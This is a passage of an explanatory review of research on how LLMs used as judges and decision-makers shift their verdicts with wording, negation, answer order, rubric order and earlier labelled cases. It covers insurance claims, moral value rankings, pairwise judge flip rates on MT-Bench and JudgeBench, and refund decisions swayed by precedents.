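About 30 people judged each claim, with "can't decide" as a third option. GPT-4's R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which Purushothama and colleagues call moderate. They used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for turning GPT-4's probabilities into verdicts. With that cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83% of claims, whereas always answering "covered" would match the majority on 61%.

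Purushothama and colleagues reasonably consider an error on one claim in six unacceptable for a court, but some of these mismatches may not be errors. If 30 people split 16 to 14, another 30 might well favor the other answer, so even a perfect model of public opinion would miss some majorities. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study by Martínez (2025) on terms from real court cases, in which GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of items overall and on 83% of those with a clear majority.

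One of the worst mismatches between GPT-4 and people concerned Belinda, a sculptor whose policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people said she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". This may be because the two were asked different questions. The prompt told GPT-4 to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably one. People were asked whether the policy covered the claim, so they could object that paint isn't water.

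GPT-4 is now an old model, and none of the 15 models could reason before answering. Purushothama and colleagues summarise a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt but still did not track human judgments well. So reasoning may largely fix the problem with negation without making a model a good guide to ordinary meaning.

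### Thousands of paraphrases

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested more rewordings of fewer cases. He took five questions about contracts, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured the relative probability of the two possible answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found considerable sensitivity to wording across different models and training methods. Some of his paraphrases changed the text substantially, so a different answer may occasionally have been sensible because the question had changed. The nine insurance questions avoid most of this problem by keeping the content fixed. Choi's five questions also provide little evidence of how common sensitivity to wording is, regardless of the number of paraphrases.

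*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) makes a different objection, that Choi reports how widely the probabilities are spread but not how often the verdict changes. If the probability of "yes" ranges from 55% to 95% across the paraphrases, "yes" is the likelier verdict every time despite the large spread. The likelier verdict can change with every paraphrase when the range is only 48% to 52%.

The spread still matters if the model samples its answers, because a model that gives "yes" a 55% probability will answer "no" in nearly half of single runs. Even a low flip rate would be a problem in a lawsuit, where each side can look for a wording that suits it. If only 1% of 2,000 paraphrases reverse the verdict, the losing side still has 20 innocent-looking prompts to choose from. Purushothama and colleagues call this search "prompt shopping".

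### Moral choices with the order reversed

The insurance questions are about whether a case falls under a vague category, while many moral experiments are about which of two values should take priority. A clearer definition of "accessory" would settle Steve's claim, but no definition would settle whether it is worse for a boy to set traps for stray cats or for a man to stop his wife from leaving home, both of which are clearly wrong. The Reddit dilemmas can involve both kinds of question, because "at fault" is vague and the narrator often has competing obligations.

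In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) studied value conflicts by asking five models which of two situations was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. They built six sets of situations, from the most to the least severe, and paired every principle with every other within each set. They gave each model all 21 pairs from each set in both orders.

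Wasson and colleagues tested whether the choices form a ranking. They don't form one if, for example, a model finds disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disrespect for authority, and disrespect for authority worse than disloyalty. The researchers read the probability of each choice from the first token and counted the likelier situation as the model's choice. Five models, six sets and two orders gave 60 groups of choices, and 36 of them formed a ranking. The model made every choice with a probability of at least 90% in only eight groups.

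Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In eight of the 30, a ranking existed in one order but not in the other. Only GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders, and it did so for two sets. In the other two unchanged combinations, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, the same cycle prevented a ranking in both orders.

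The figure of 26 out of 30 counts any difference, however small. For the most severe set, GPT-5.2's two rankings differed only in the order of sanctity and authority, which were next to each other, so one of its 21 choices changed. Comparing the published rankings shows that 18 of the 21 choices changed for Grok's fourth set and 20 for Gemini's fifth. If a model's choice changes when the two situations swap places, it has picked the same position both times. On those two sets, position therefore affected Grok's and Gemini's choices far more than what the situations described.

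A ranking can even arise from position alone. Suppose an experimenter lists the seven principles and, in every pair, puts first the one that comes earlier in the list. A model that always picks the first situation will then reproduce the list as a perfect ranking. If the order within each pair is reversed, the model will produce the reverse ranking. Wasson and colleagues accept that a ranking doesn't prove that a model weighs moral values, and regard it only as a minimum requirement.

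Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all the sets and both orders. Four of the five models then had rankings, which were nearly identical, with violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of averaging and report that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. In their tables, however, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking for the fourth set in both orders.

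If a model has a constant preference for one position, averaging over the two orders may reveal a tendency that the preference had hidden, because the preference helps a situation in one order and hurts it equally in the other. But the average does not show that the tendency is about principles. In every set, people had rated the violation of physical care as more severe than the act of disloyalty, so a model that responds only to severity would tend to rank them the same way.

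Wasson and colleagues cite Oh and Demberg (2025) as further evidence that small changes to a prompt's structure can alter models' moral judgments. None of these findings shows that models are least consistent near the boundary of a category, because a value conflict has no such boundary. But value conflicts can be near-ties, and a small preference for the option in one position will decide a near-tie for the same mathematical reason that it decides a borderline case.

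### Position, label or the word "no"?

A model that favours the first option may be responding to its position or to its label, since the first option is usually also "A" or "1". Reordering the texts while the labels stay in place cannot show which of the two causes the bias. In the moral experiment, "Situation 1" always came first, so Grok's bias towards it may have come from its position or its number.

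An experimenter can separate the effects of position and label by also moving the labels. This gives four versions of each question, a crossed design in which every position occurs with every label. Suppose the preferences add to the log-odds of "covered", as in the earlier formula. In the example below, the evidence adds 0.2, the first position adds 0.6 to an option, the second subtracts 0.6, and the letter B has the same effect as the first position.

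| Listed first | Listed second | Log-odds of "covered" | Probability of "covered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Covered | B. Not covered | 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 55% |
| A. Not covered | B. Covered | 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2 | 55% |
| B. Covered | A. Not covered | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 80% |
| B. Not covered | A. Covered | 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −1.0 | 27% |

The usual test compares only the top two rows. Here it would show no bias, because the preference for the first position and the preference for B cancel out. Comparing all four rows separates the two. The average log-odds is 0.8 when "covered" is listed first and −0.4 when it is listed second, and half the difference, 0.6, is the preference for the first position. The same calculation gives the preference for B when applied to the rows where "covered" is A and those where it is B.

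Detecting a preference for the word "no" requires a different comparison, in which "no" sometimes means "covered" and sometimes "not covered". The experimenter can ask "Is John covered?" and "Is John not covered?", each with "yes or no" and with "no or yes". Purushothama and colleagues used three of these four versions. Three are enough to estimate the effects of the evidence, a preference for one word, and a preference for whichever word comes first, if those effects simply add up. The experimenter could test that assumption by adding the missing version, "Is John not covered, no or yes?"

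If a model overlooks the word "not", its errors can look like a bias towards one answer. When a customer is clearly covered, it will answer "yes" to both "Is this claim covered?" and "Is this claim not covered?", just as a model biased towards "yes" would. Comparing answers over many claims distinguishes the two, because a biased model favours the same word each time, whereas a model that overlooks "not" will answer "no" to both questions when the customer clearly isn't covered. Its answers to the negated question will therefore correlate negatively with people's, as Purushothama and colleagues found for Llama 70B on some negated questions. Asking "Is this claim excluded?" instead of "Is this claim not covered?" would avoid the problem.

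A model may also favour one verdict regardless of the words that express it. Llama 8B's 138 rejections on the plain question could come from a tendency to answer "no" or from a tendency to deny cover. If it had answered "no" to all seven yes-or-no questions, at most six of its nine verdicts on any claim could have agreed, but at least seven agreed on 93 of the 138 claims. So the word "no" can't be the whole explanation. The crossed design can't distinguish a tendency to deny cover from weak evidence, because both lower the log-odds of "covered" equally in every version. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to include claims that are obviously covered and see whether the model rejects those too.

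## How does swapping two answers change an AI judge's preference?

Swapping two answers changes an LLM judge's preference in under a tenth to three quarters of pairs, depending on the judge, the answers and what counts as a change. The order of the options also affected answers to the insurance and moral questions. Developers use judges' verdicts to rank chatbots and train new ones, so a judge's preference for one position can decide which model looks better.

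### The swap test

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks the better answer or, in some designs, declares a tie. The swap test runs this comparison twice, once with A first and once with B first. A judge that ignores order picks the same answer both times. A position flip occurs when A wins in one order and B wins in the other. Some researchers also count a win that turns into a tie as a flip, which raises their flip rates.

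Zheng and colleagues (2023) documented the effect in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts that researchers still use to test judges. Around the same time, Wang and colleagues showed that the order of the answers could change which model won. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that Wang's team and a later study by Shi and colleagues found flip rates of 25% to 50%.

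### Separating position from chance

A judge that samples its answers at random will sometimes pick different winners even when the order stays the same. Suppose it picks A with probability a when A comes first and with probability b when A comes second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) if A comes first, or 2b(1 − b) if A comes second. Subtracting the average of these two same-order rates from the opposite-order rate leaves (a − b)², the square of the change in A's probability caused by the swap.

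| Hypothetical judge | A wins when first | A wins when second | Same-order repeats that disagree | Swaps that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no position bias | 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Random, prefers the first answer | 80% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Never random, always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The unbiased judge in the top row flips on 42% of swap tests. The judge below it is 30 percentage points less likely to pick A when A moves to second place, yet it flips only slightly more often, because 0.3 squared is 0.09. A flip rate from one run in each order can make an unbiased judge look biased, and it can hide a large bias among random changes. An experimenter can estimate a and b separately by repeating the runs in each order. If the judge never varies when the order is fixed, one run in each order is enough.

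A very high flip rate proves position bias even without repeat runs. If order has no effect, two runs can disagree at most 50% of the time when there are two possible verdicts, and at most 67% of the time when there are three.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point using log-odds in *BayesJudge*. As with the order of answer options, comparing the two orders separates the judge's preference from the position effect. For the second judge in the table, the log-odds of A winning are 1.39 in the first order and 0 in the second, so the preference (half their sum) and the position effect (half their difference) are both about 0.69. Someone who saw only the first order couldn't tell how much of the 1.39 came from each.

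Zhang and colleagues also prove that forcing a choice hides ties. If A wins 60% of forced choices, the two answers may never tie, or they may usually tie, with A preferred the rest of the time. In simulated data where they knew the true probability of a tie, their method underestimated it by about 10 percentage points when choices were forced, even after 1,000 comparisons.

### Close answers and borderline cases

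Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, a finding that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits to Shi and colleagues. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shi's team found no comparable effect from a difference in length.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges are less consistent when answers are closer in quality, using two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. For the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer per question. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. A separate scoring model rated the hard answers as closer in quality, and 20 researchers who compared a sample took 10.4 minutes per hard pair and 7.3 minutes per easy pair. The judges were about three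 times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent preferences on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs.

These rates include chance variation, because each judge evaluated each pair only once in each order. Feng and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two Qwen models and got almost identical overall scores, but individual verdicts can change even when the overall score stays steady.

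The earlier log-odds formula predicts this pattern even if the judge's position bias is equally strong on every pair, because a small bias can change the verdict on a near-tie, just as it can on a borderline case.

Still, near-ties differ from borderline cases in two ways. A borderline case lies close to the boundary of a category, whereas a near-tie is a relation between two answers, so two essays can be nearly tied even when both are clearly excellent. A near-tie can also have a correct answer. JudgeBench, another common test for judges, labels answers by objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. A correct proof and a proof with a subtle mistake may look equally good to a judge that misses the mistake. A careful check would settle which proof is better, but no further checking would settle a borderline case in the strict sense.

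Norman and colleagues found that seven of 16 judges flipped at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The rate fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. This suggests that flips depend on how well the judge can tell the answers apart, and not only on how different the answers are. Treating a flip as proof of a tie can therefore be a mistake. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a remedy based on swapping the answers lowered judges' accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on a test where one answer was clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts.

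### How often recent judges flip

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in March and April 2026, with 21 judges that included the leading models of the time. They set the temperature to 0, and for 16 of the judges they repeated each comparison three to five times. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers that contained advertising. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models.

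| Study | Judges | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Repeats in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 3 small models | 25%, 44% and 76% | Overall scores only |
| *LLMAdBench* | 8 models | 31% on average, 24% at best | None |
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench | 16 models | 9% (median) | 3 to 5 runs |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench | 16 models | 17% (median) | 3 to 5 runs |
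| Shaik and colleagues, MT-Bench | 4 small models | 17% to 38% | None |
| Shaik and colleagues, JudgeBench | 4 small models | 32% to 50% | 100 pairs |

The figures from Feng and colleagues come from a separate check on 1,120 pairs, which counted a win that became a tie as a change. Llama 3 8B changed its verdict most often, on 76% of pairs. With three possible verdicts, chance alone can't explain a rate above 67%, so this judge must have had a position bias. Chance could in principle explain the rates for Qwen 3 4B (44%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (25%). *LLMAdBench* has the same difficulty separating chance from position bias, because its eight judges saw each comparison only once in each order.

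Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench departed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They conclude that frontier and reasoning models tend to be less biased than small, cheap ones. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini are clear exceptions, with gaps of 8.3 and 1.3 points respectively.

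Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement between repeated runs, so it would look very reliable in a test that didn't swap the answers.

The gap from 50% measures only net preference. A judge that favours the first answer on ten pairs and the second on ten others gets a gap of zero, although it flipped on all 20. If there are no ties, a gap of 5 points requires at least 10% of pairs to flip. Some published figures are inconsistent with this minimum. Llama 3.3 70B has a gap of 5.7 points, which would require a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but its reported rate on MT-Bench is 7.7%. Perhaps the two measurements used different comparisons, or ties reduced the first answer's share of wins. Small differences between judges on this measure therefore deserve little weight.

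Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, to keep the comparison fair and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. The same models might do better or worse with reasoning on.

### *The Coin Flip Judge?*

Yagubyan had two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4o the other. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in the majority of runs on 72% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 59%. Only the 72% differed significantly from an even split.

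These percentages may not measure position. In the paper, "A" means both the answer shown first and the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, although the order was shuffled between runs. If the verdicts were tallied by answer, the 72% would mean that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred its own answers, a possibility that Yagubyan partly acknowledges. If they were tallied by position, the low flip rates would be very strange. On half of the questions, no more than 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority, so it would have had to pick the same position almost every time, no matter which answer was there.

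It is more plausible that the tally was by answer, in which case those low flip rates would be evidence that order rarely mattered on many of the questions. This would also undermine the claim that 24 of the 29 questions showed significant position bias, because that count includes every question on which one label won significantly more than half the runs. A judge that picked the better answer regardless of order would produce the same result.

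The temperature test has a similar ambiguity. When Yagubyan set the temperature to 0 and ran each comparison ten times, the average share of verdicts outside the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on seven questions, and on one of them, half the verdicts fell outside the majority. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from rounding and batching on the provider's computers. But if the order of the answers was still shuffled, position bias could also cause it, even in a judge with no randomness.

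The answers were close in quality by the judges' own scores, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied much more on coding questions, where 39% differed from the majority verdict, than on roleplay questions, where fewer than 5% did. Each category had only about three questions, so this difference could easily be chance, but it is the reverse of what one might expect if inconsistency came mainly from matters of taste.

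### Do flips signal wrong verdicts?

Shaik and colleagues controlled for randomness more directly. They ran three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware at temperature 0. No verdict changed when they repeated 100 JudgeBench comparisons in the same order, but between 19 and 47 changed, depending on the judge, when they swapped the answers. Zero changes in 100 repeats could still mean a true rate of up to about 3%, but nearly all the changes after swapping must have come from the new order.

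Across 534 JudgeBench pairs, the judges' verdicts in the original order were correct 60% to 69% of the time when swapping the answers did not flip the verdict, and 47% to 51% of the time when it did.

The lower figure follows almost automatically from the definition. A judge that flips picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, so its accuracy over both orders is exactly 50%. The figure for stable pairs is more informative. Even when a judge preferred the same answer in both orders, it was wrong on about a third of the pairs, so a consistent preference is only weak evidence that the judge is right.

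Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict whether swapping the answers would change the verdict, without running the second order. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, recorded just before it produced its verdict. They scored the classifier by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a pair that flips than to one that doesn't, so 50% is chance. It scored 62% for Llama and 85% for the largest Qwen model. A classifier that instead used the judge's stated confidence, the scores of the verdict tokens, the lengths of the answers and the original choice scored 6 to 11 percentage points lower.

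The activation classifier also reached 69% to 85% on MT-Bench without retraining, so the activations contain information about flips that carries over to quite different comparisons. Shaik and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the model uses that information or that the information causes the flip. The activations might, for example, reflect how hard the pair is to judge.

### The order of the scores

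A judge can have a position bias even when it sees only one answer. Many prompts include a rubric, which lists what each score from 1 to 5 means. The boundaries between scores are usually vague, so an answer between a 3 and a 4 is a borderline case in a way that a near-tie between two answers isn't.

Xu and colleagues gave six open models the same texts with the five score descriptions in ten different orders, arranged so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each of the two close to 20% of the time.

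When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, a criterion's position in the list also affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

These shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by their scores under one fixed order of descriptions, and then by their average scores over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures probably overstate the effect of position. At temperature 0, a fixed order gives an answer nearly the same whole-number score every time, so several answers may tie for first place, whereas averaging over ten orders separates them. That would help explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position.

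### A judge with little preference for position

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used an AI judge for something closer to a policy decision. Five versions of a Llama model answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles for AI behaviour, which a broadly representative group of about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order each time.

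Position made little difference overall. An answer ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its place in the prompt, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. With 15,000 rankings, that spread is too large to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than the preferences of Qwen 3 8B or Gemma 3 27B.

Individual rankings may still have depended on order. Fleiss' kappa for the winner across the five rankings of the same answers was 0.71, which means two rankings named different winners roughly 23% of the time. Because the order changed each time, some of this disagreement may come from order effects that favour the first answer on one question and the last on another. Some may also be random. Sana and colleagues did not repeat rankings in the same order, so their results can't separate the two causes.

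### Possible causes

Most language models process text in one direction, so a model's internal representation of the second answer can draw on the first, but not vice versa. This asymmetry makes order effects possible but doesn't predict which position will benefit. Xu and colleagues found opposite preferences in models that received identical prompts, which suggests that each model's training matters too. The list format doesn't explain the bias, which was about 20% stronger when they wrote the score descriptions as ordinary prose.

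Random sampling can cause flips, but it isn't the source of the bias. Shaik and colleagues saw many flips without sampling, and Xu and colleagues found about the same bias at every temperature from 0 to 1.

The evidence better supports the idea that judges choose by position when they cannot tell the answers apart. This idea fits the results for close answers and the higher flip rates that many judges had on JudgeBench. It explains when position matters, but not why one model prefers the first position and another the last.

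Feng and colleagues propose that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call "situational preference". As evidence, they report that inconsistency within pairs fell by 16.1% when judges first wrote their own criteria. That leaves most of the inconsistency unexplained, and writing criteria might help for other reasons, such as drawing the judge's attention to details it would otherwise miss.

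More reasoning has had mixed effects. Feng and colleagues found only a minor improvement. Xu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B score stories, and their bias measure fell from 151 to 43 when they raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, then rose to 58 at high effort.

None of these experiments intervened on a model's internal workings. A more direct test would alter the activations that predict a flip and check whether the judge then prefers the same answer in both orders.

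## How do earlier cases in the prompt shift the next verdict?

Earlier cases can move the next verdict towards their own verdicts or away from them. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved far more borderline requests when similar past cases in the prompt were marked APPROVE instead of DENY, but fewer when the facts of those past cases supported approval.

An earlier case can add up to three things to a prompt: its facts, a recorded verdict, and the model's own answer if the model judged the case in the same conversation. Psychologists call a shift towards earlier cases assimilation and a shift away from them contrast. Most experiments change the facts and the verdicts together, so it is hard to tell which caused a shift.

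### Labels on worked examples

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show the model what they want. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how such examples affected GPT-3. In one task, the model saw four labelled sentences from film reviews and had to classify a new sentence as positive or negative.

GPT-3 favoured the label that was more common among the examples (majority-label bias) and the labels nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). The two biases can conflict. After three positive examples and a final negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although only half were. Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

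These biases typically shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many sentences positive, but raising the probability required for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made 94% of its verdicts correct. That is a constant bias of about 0.75 in the log-odds formula used earlier.

Majority-label bias is weaker in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). The bias still appears in *BiasICL* (2025), where models that read medical images gave a diagnosis more often when it was more common among the examples.

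GPT-3 had to infer the task almost entirely from the examples, so copying their labels was not obviously a mistake. A refund desk, however, is supposed to decide each request by its written rules.

### Recorded decisions on similar cases

Yao and colleagues tested what happens when a model has both written rules and past decisions. They gave DeepSeek the refund request from the Steam customer whose game had lost its online co-op mode, along with three past cases that copied the request but changed a few details so that the rules called for denial. In one, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency. In another, the customer had been banned for cheating in that game. In the third, the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

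| Past cases in the prompt | Refunds approved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| Three, marked DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same three, marked APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same three, with no decision | 0 of 6 |

The customer's request and the rules were the same every time. In one of the approvals, DeepSeek's output gave the loss of the co-op mode as a valid reason for a refund "as in similar past cases".

The main experiment repeated this with 65 borderline requests under paraphrases of nine public policies. Each request had three near-copies with facts that called for approval and three with facts that called for denial. For the Steam request, the approvable near-copies differed only in playing time, between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. DeepSeek judged every request six times in each condition. Without past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

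| Decision on all three past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 38.5 percentage points in the left column and 44.9 in the right. Yao and colleagues call the average, 41.7 points, the label effect. The label effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests. On invented policies, which no model could have seen in training, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

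The facts had the opposite effect. In the middle row, where the past cases had no decisions, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower with approvable facts than with deniable facts. For Luna the difference was 21.0 points.

Even correct precedents can fail to work as examples. When the past cases had approvable facts and were approved, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests, a smaller share than with no past cases.

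The most extreme rates came from past cases whose decisions contradicted the rules. This makes some sense if the model takes those decisions at face value. A shop that refunded someone after 120 hours of play should surely refund someone after three hours, and a shop that refused someone after 40 minutes probably won't refund them. The Steam policy leaves requests like this one to the reviewer's discretion, so how lenient past reviewers were is arguably relevant. But this reasoning can't explain the middle row, because those past cases had no decisions.

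### Why approvable facts lower approval

The approvable cases account for most of the facts' effect. In a second run, Yao and colleagues compared each set of unlabelled cases with a database search that found nothing. Approvable cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 22.3 points. Deniable cases raised it by 6.7 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.2 to 15.2, so that rise could be due to chance.

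Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the approvable cases to identify what the new request lacks, such as a playing time under two hours. Or it may apply a stricter standard to a request after strong ones, whatever their strengths are. Only the second would be a plain contrast bias.

In Yao and colleagues' study, three annotators judged 40 of the requests using the policy but no past cases, then agreed on a verdict for each. Past cases with approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points on the 19 requests that the annotators approved and by 23.3 points on the 20 that they denied. If these cases merely exposed real weaknesses in the requests, they should have lowered approval mainly on the requests that the annotators denied.

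So on the 19 approved requests, the facts moved DeepSeek away from the human verdict. The comparison between the two groups is much weaker evidence, because its 95% interval includes effects about 25 points stronger in either group. The human consensus is also only a proxy for the right answer, since a request that is borderline in the strict sense may not have one.

The check doesn't rule out that the model looks for what the request lacks. A model could correctly notice that the Steam customer played too long to get an automatic refund, then give this too much weight even though the policy still allows a discretionary one. Yao and colleagues propose a better test, using approvable cases whose strengths are unrelated to the request's weaknesses. Those cases wouldn't draw attention to anything the request lacks, so a drop in approval would point to a contrast bias.

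### Do the past cases have to be near-copies?

A real database rarely contains three near-copies of a new request, so Yao and colleagues also paired each request with the past cases they had written for another request under the same policy.

| Past cases | Effect of APPROVE instead of DENY | Effect of approvable instead of deniable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | +42.7 points | −29.0 points |
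| Near-copies of another request | +9.0 points | −22.3 points |

The label effect fell by about four fifths, and the 95% interval for what remained started at zero. The effect of the facts shrank much less, and the reduction could be due to chance. DeepSeek thus seems to rely on a recorded decision mainly when the case closely resembles the new one. But earlier cases with approvable facts made it stricter even when they involved a different kind of request.

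This result does not separate the two explanations for the effect of the facts. For 52 of the 65 requests, every approvable case borrowed from the other request met a rule that one of the request's own approvable near-copies also met. The borrowed cases could therefore still show the model what the request lacked.

The label effect was similar whether the past cases appeared in a user message (43.4 points), a model message (46.3) or database search results (40.8). It fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points when DeepSeek reasoned before answering. But reasoning also cut DeepSeek's approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, and this stricter baseline may explain part of the drop.

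Mistakes in a database of past cases can spread to new verdicts. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in such a database and showed DeepSeek three cases chosen by keyword search. DeepSeek's verdicts moved 18.3 points in the direction of the errors when the reversed decisions were picked at random, and 40.2 points when they were those the search ranked highest. Part of this was background variation, because the same measure gave 7.8 and 18.6 points, respectively, when DeepSeek saw no past cases.

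### Labels on less borderline requests

Yao and colleagues chose the 65 requests because DeepSeek's verdicts on them were split, so an average over them overstates the effect labels would have on ordinary refund requests, most of which are presumably clearer.

When DeepSeek's prompt contained past cases borrowed from another request, the label effect was 11.5 points on the selected requests and 4.0 on 72 requests from outside the selection. Yao and colleagues also grouped all 137 requests by DeepSeek's verdicts in four new runs without past cases. The effect was 13.1 points where those verdicts were mixed, 9.8 where it always approved and −0.3 where it always denied. The 9.8 figure is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.5 to 22.1. Borrowed cases have little effect even on borderline requests, so the experiment can't show what near-copies would do to clear ones.

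Luna's results suggest that near-copies can change verdicts that look settled. Without past cases, Luna gave the same verdict in all six runs on 45 of the 65 requests, yet the label effect on those 45 was still 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20. Six identical verdicts don't prove that a model is certain, but a small bias would hardly be enough to produce a 27.2-point effect. For example, lowering the probability of approval from 95% to 68% takes a change of about 2.2 in the log-odds.

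Yao and colleagues also tried 24 requests that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek got 79.9% right when it saw the requests alone, 93.8% when the prompt included correctly decided cases, and 81.2% when it included wrongly decided ones. The difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. Accuracy with the wrong decisions was no lower than without any earlier cases, so they seem to have had little harmful effect where the rules gave a definite answer.

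### Scoring documents in a batch

Verdicts can also shift when the model judges the earlier cases itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested this by having models score how relevant documents were to a search query, from 0 to 3, a routine task in search engine evaluation. Each batch began with either irrelevant documents (score 0) or highly relevant ones (score 3). The remaining documents were the same in both versions, and human assessors had given each of them a 2.

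Most models scored the later documents lower when the earlier ones were highly relevant. Chen and colleagues call this threshold priming, because the earlier documents seem to set the standard for the later ones. Other researchers had already reported the effect in human assessors. On the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-4o gave the later documents an average score of 1.74 after four irrelevant documents and 0.88 after four highly relevant ones.

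The table shows scores for the later documents, averaged over the paper's ten queries.

| Model | After 4 irrelevant | After 4 highly relevant | After 8 irrelevant | After 8 highly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.67 | 1.08 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.86 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.07 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.75 |

Llama 2 70B was the exception. With four earlier and four later documents, it scored the later ones lower after highly relevant documents, as the other models did. With four earlier and eight later documents, the difference was not significant, and with eight of each, the model scored the later documents slightly higher after highly relevant ones. The effect also depended on the query. On a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o gave later documents higher scores after four highly relevant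 documents than after four irrelevant ones.

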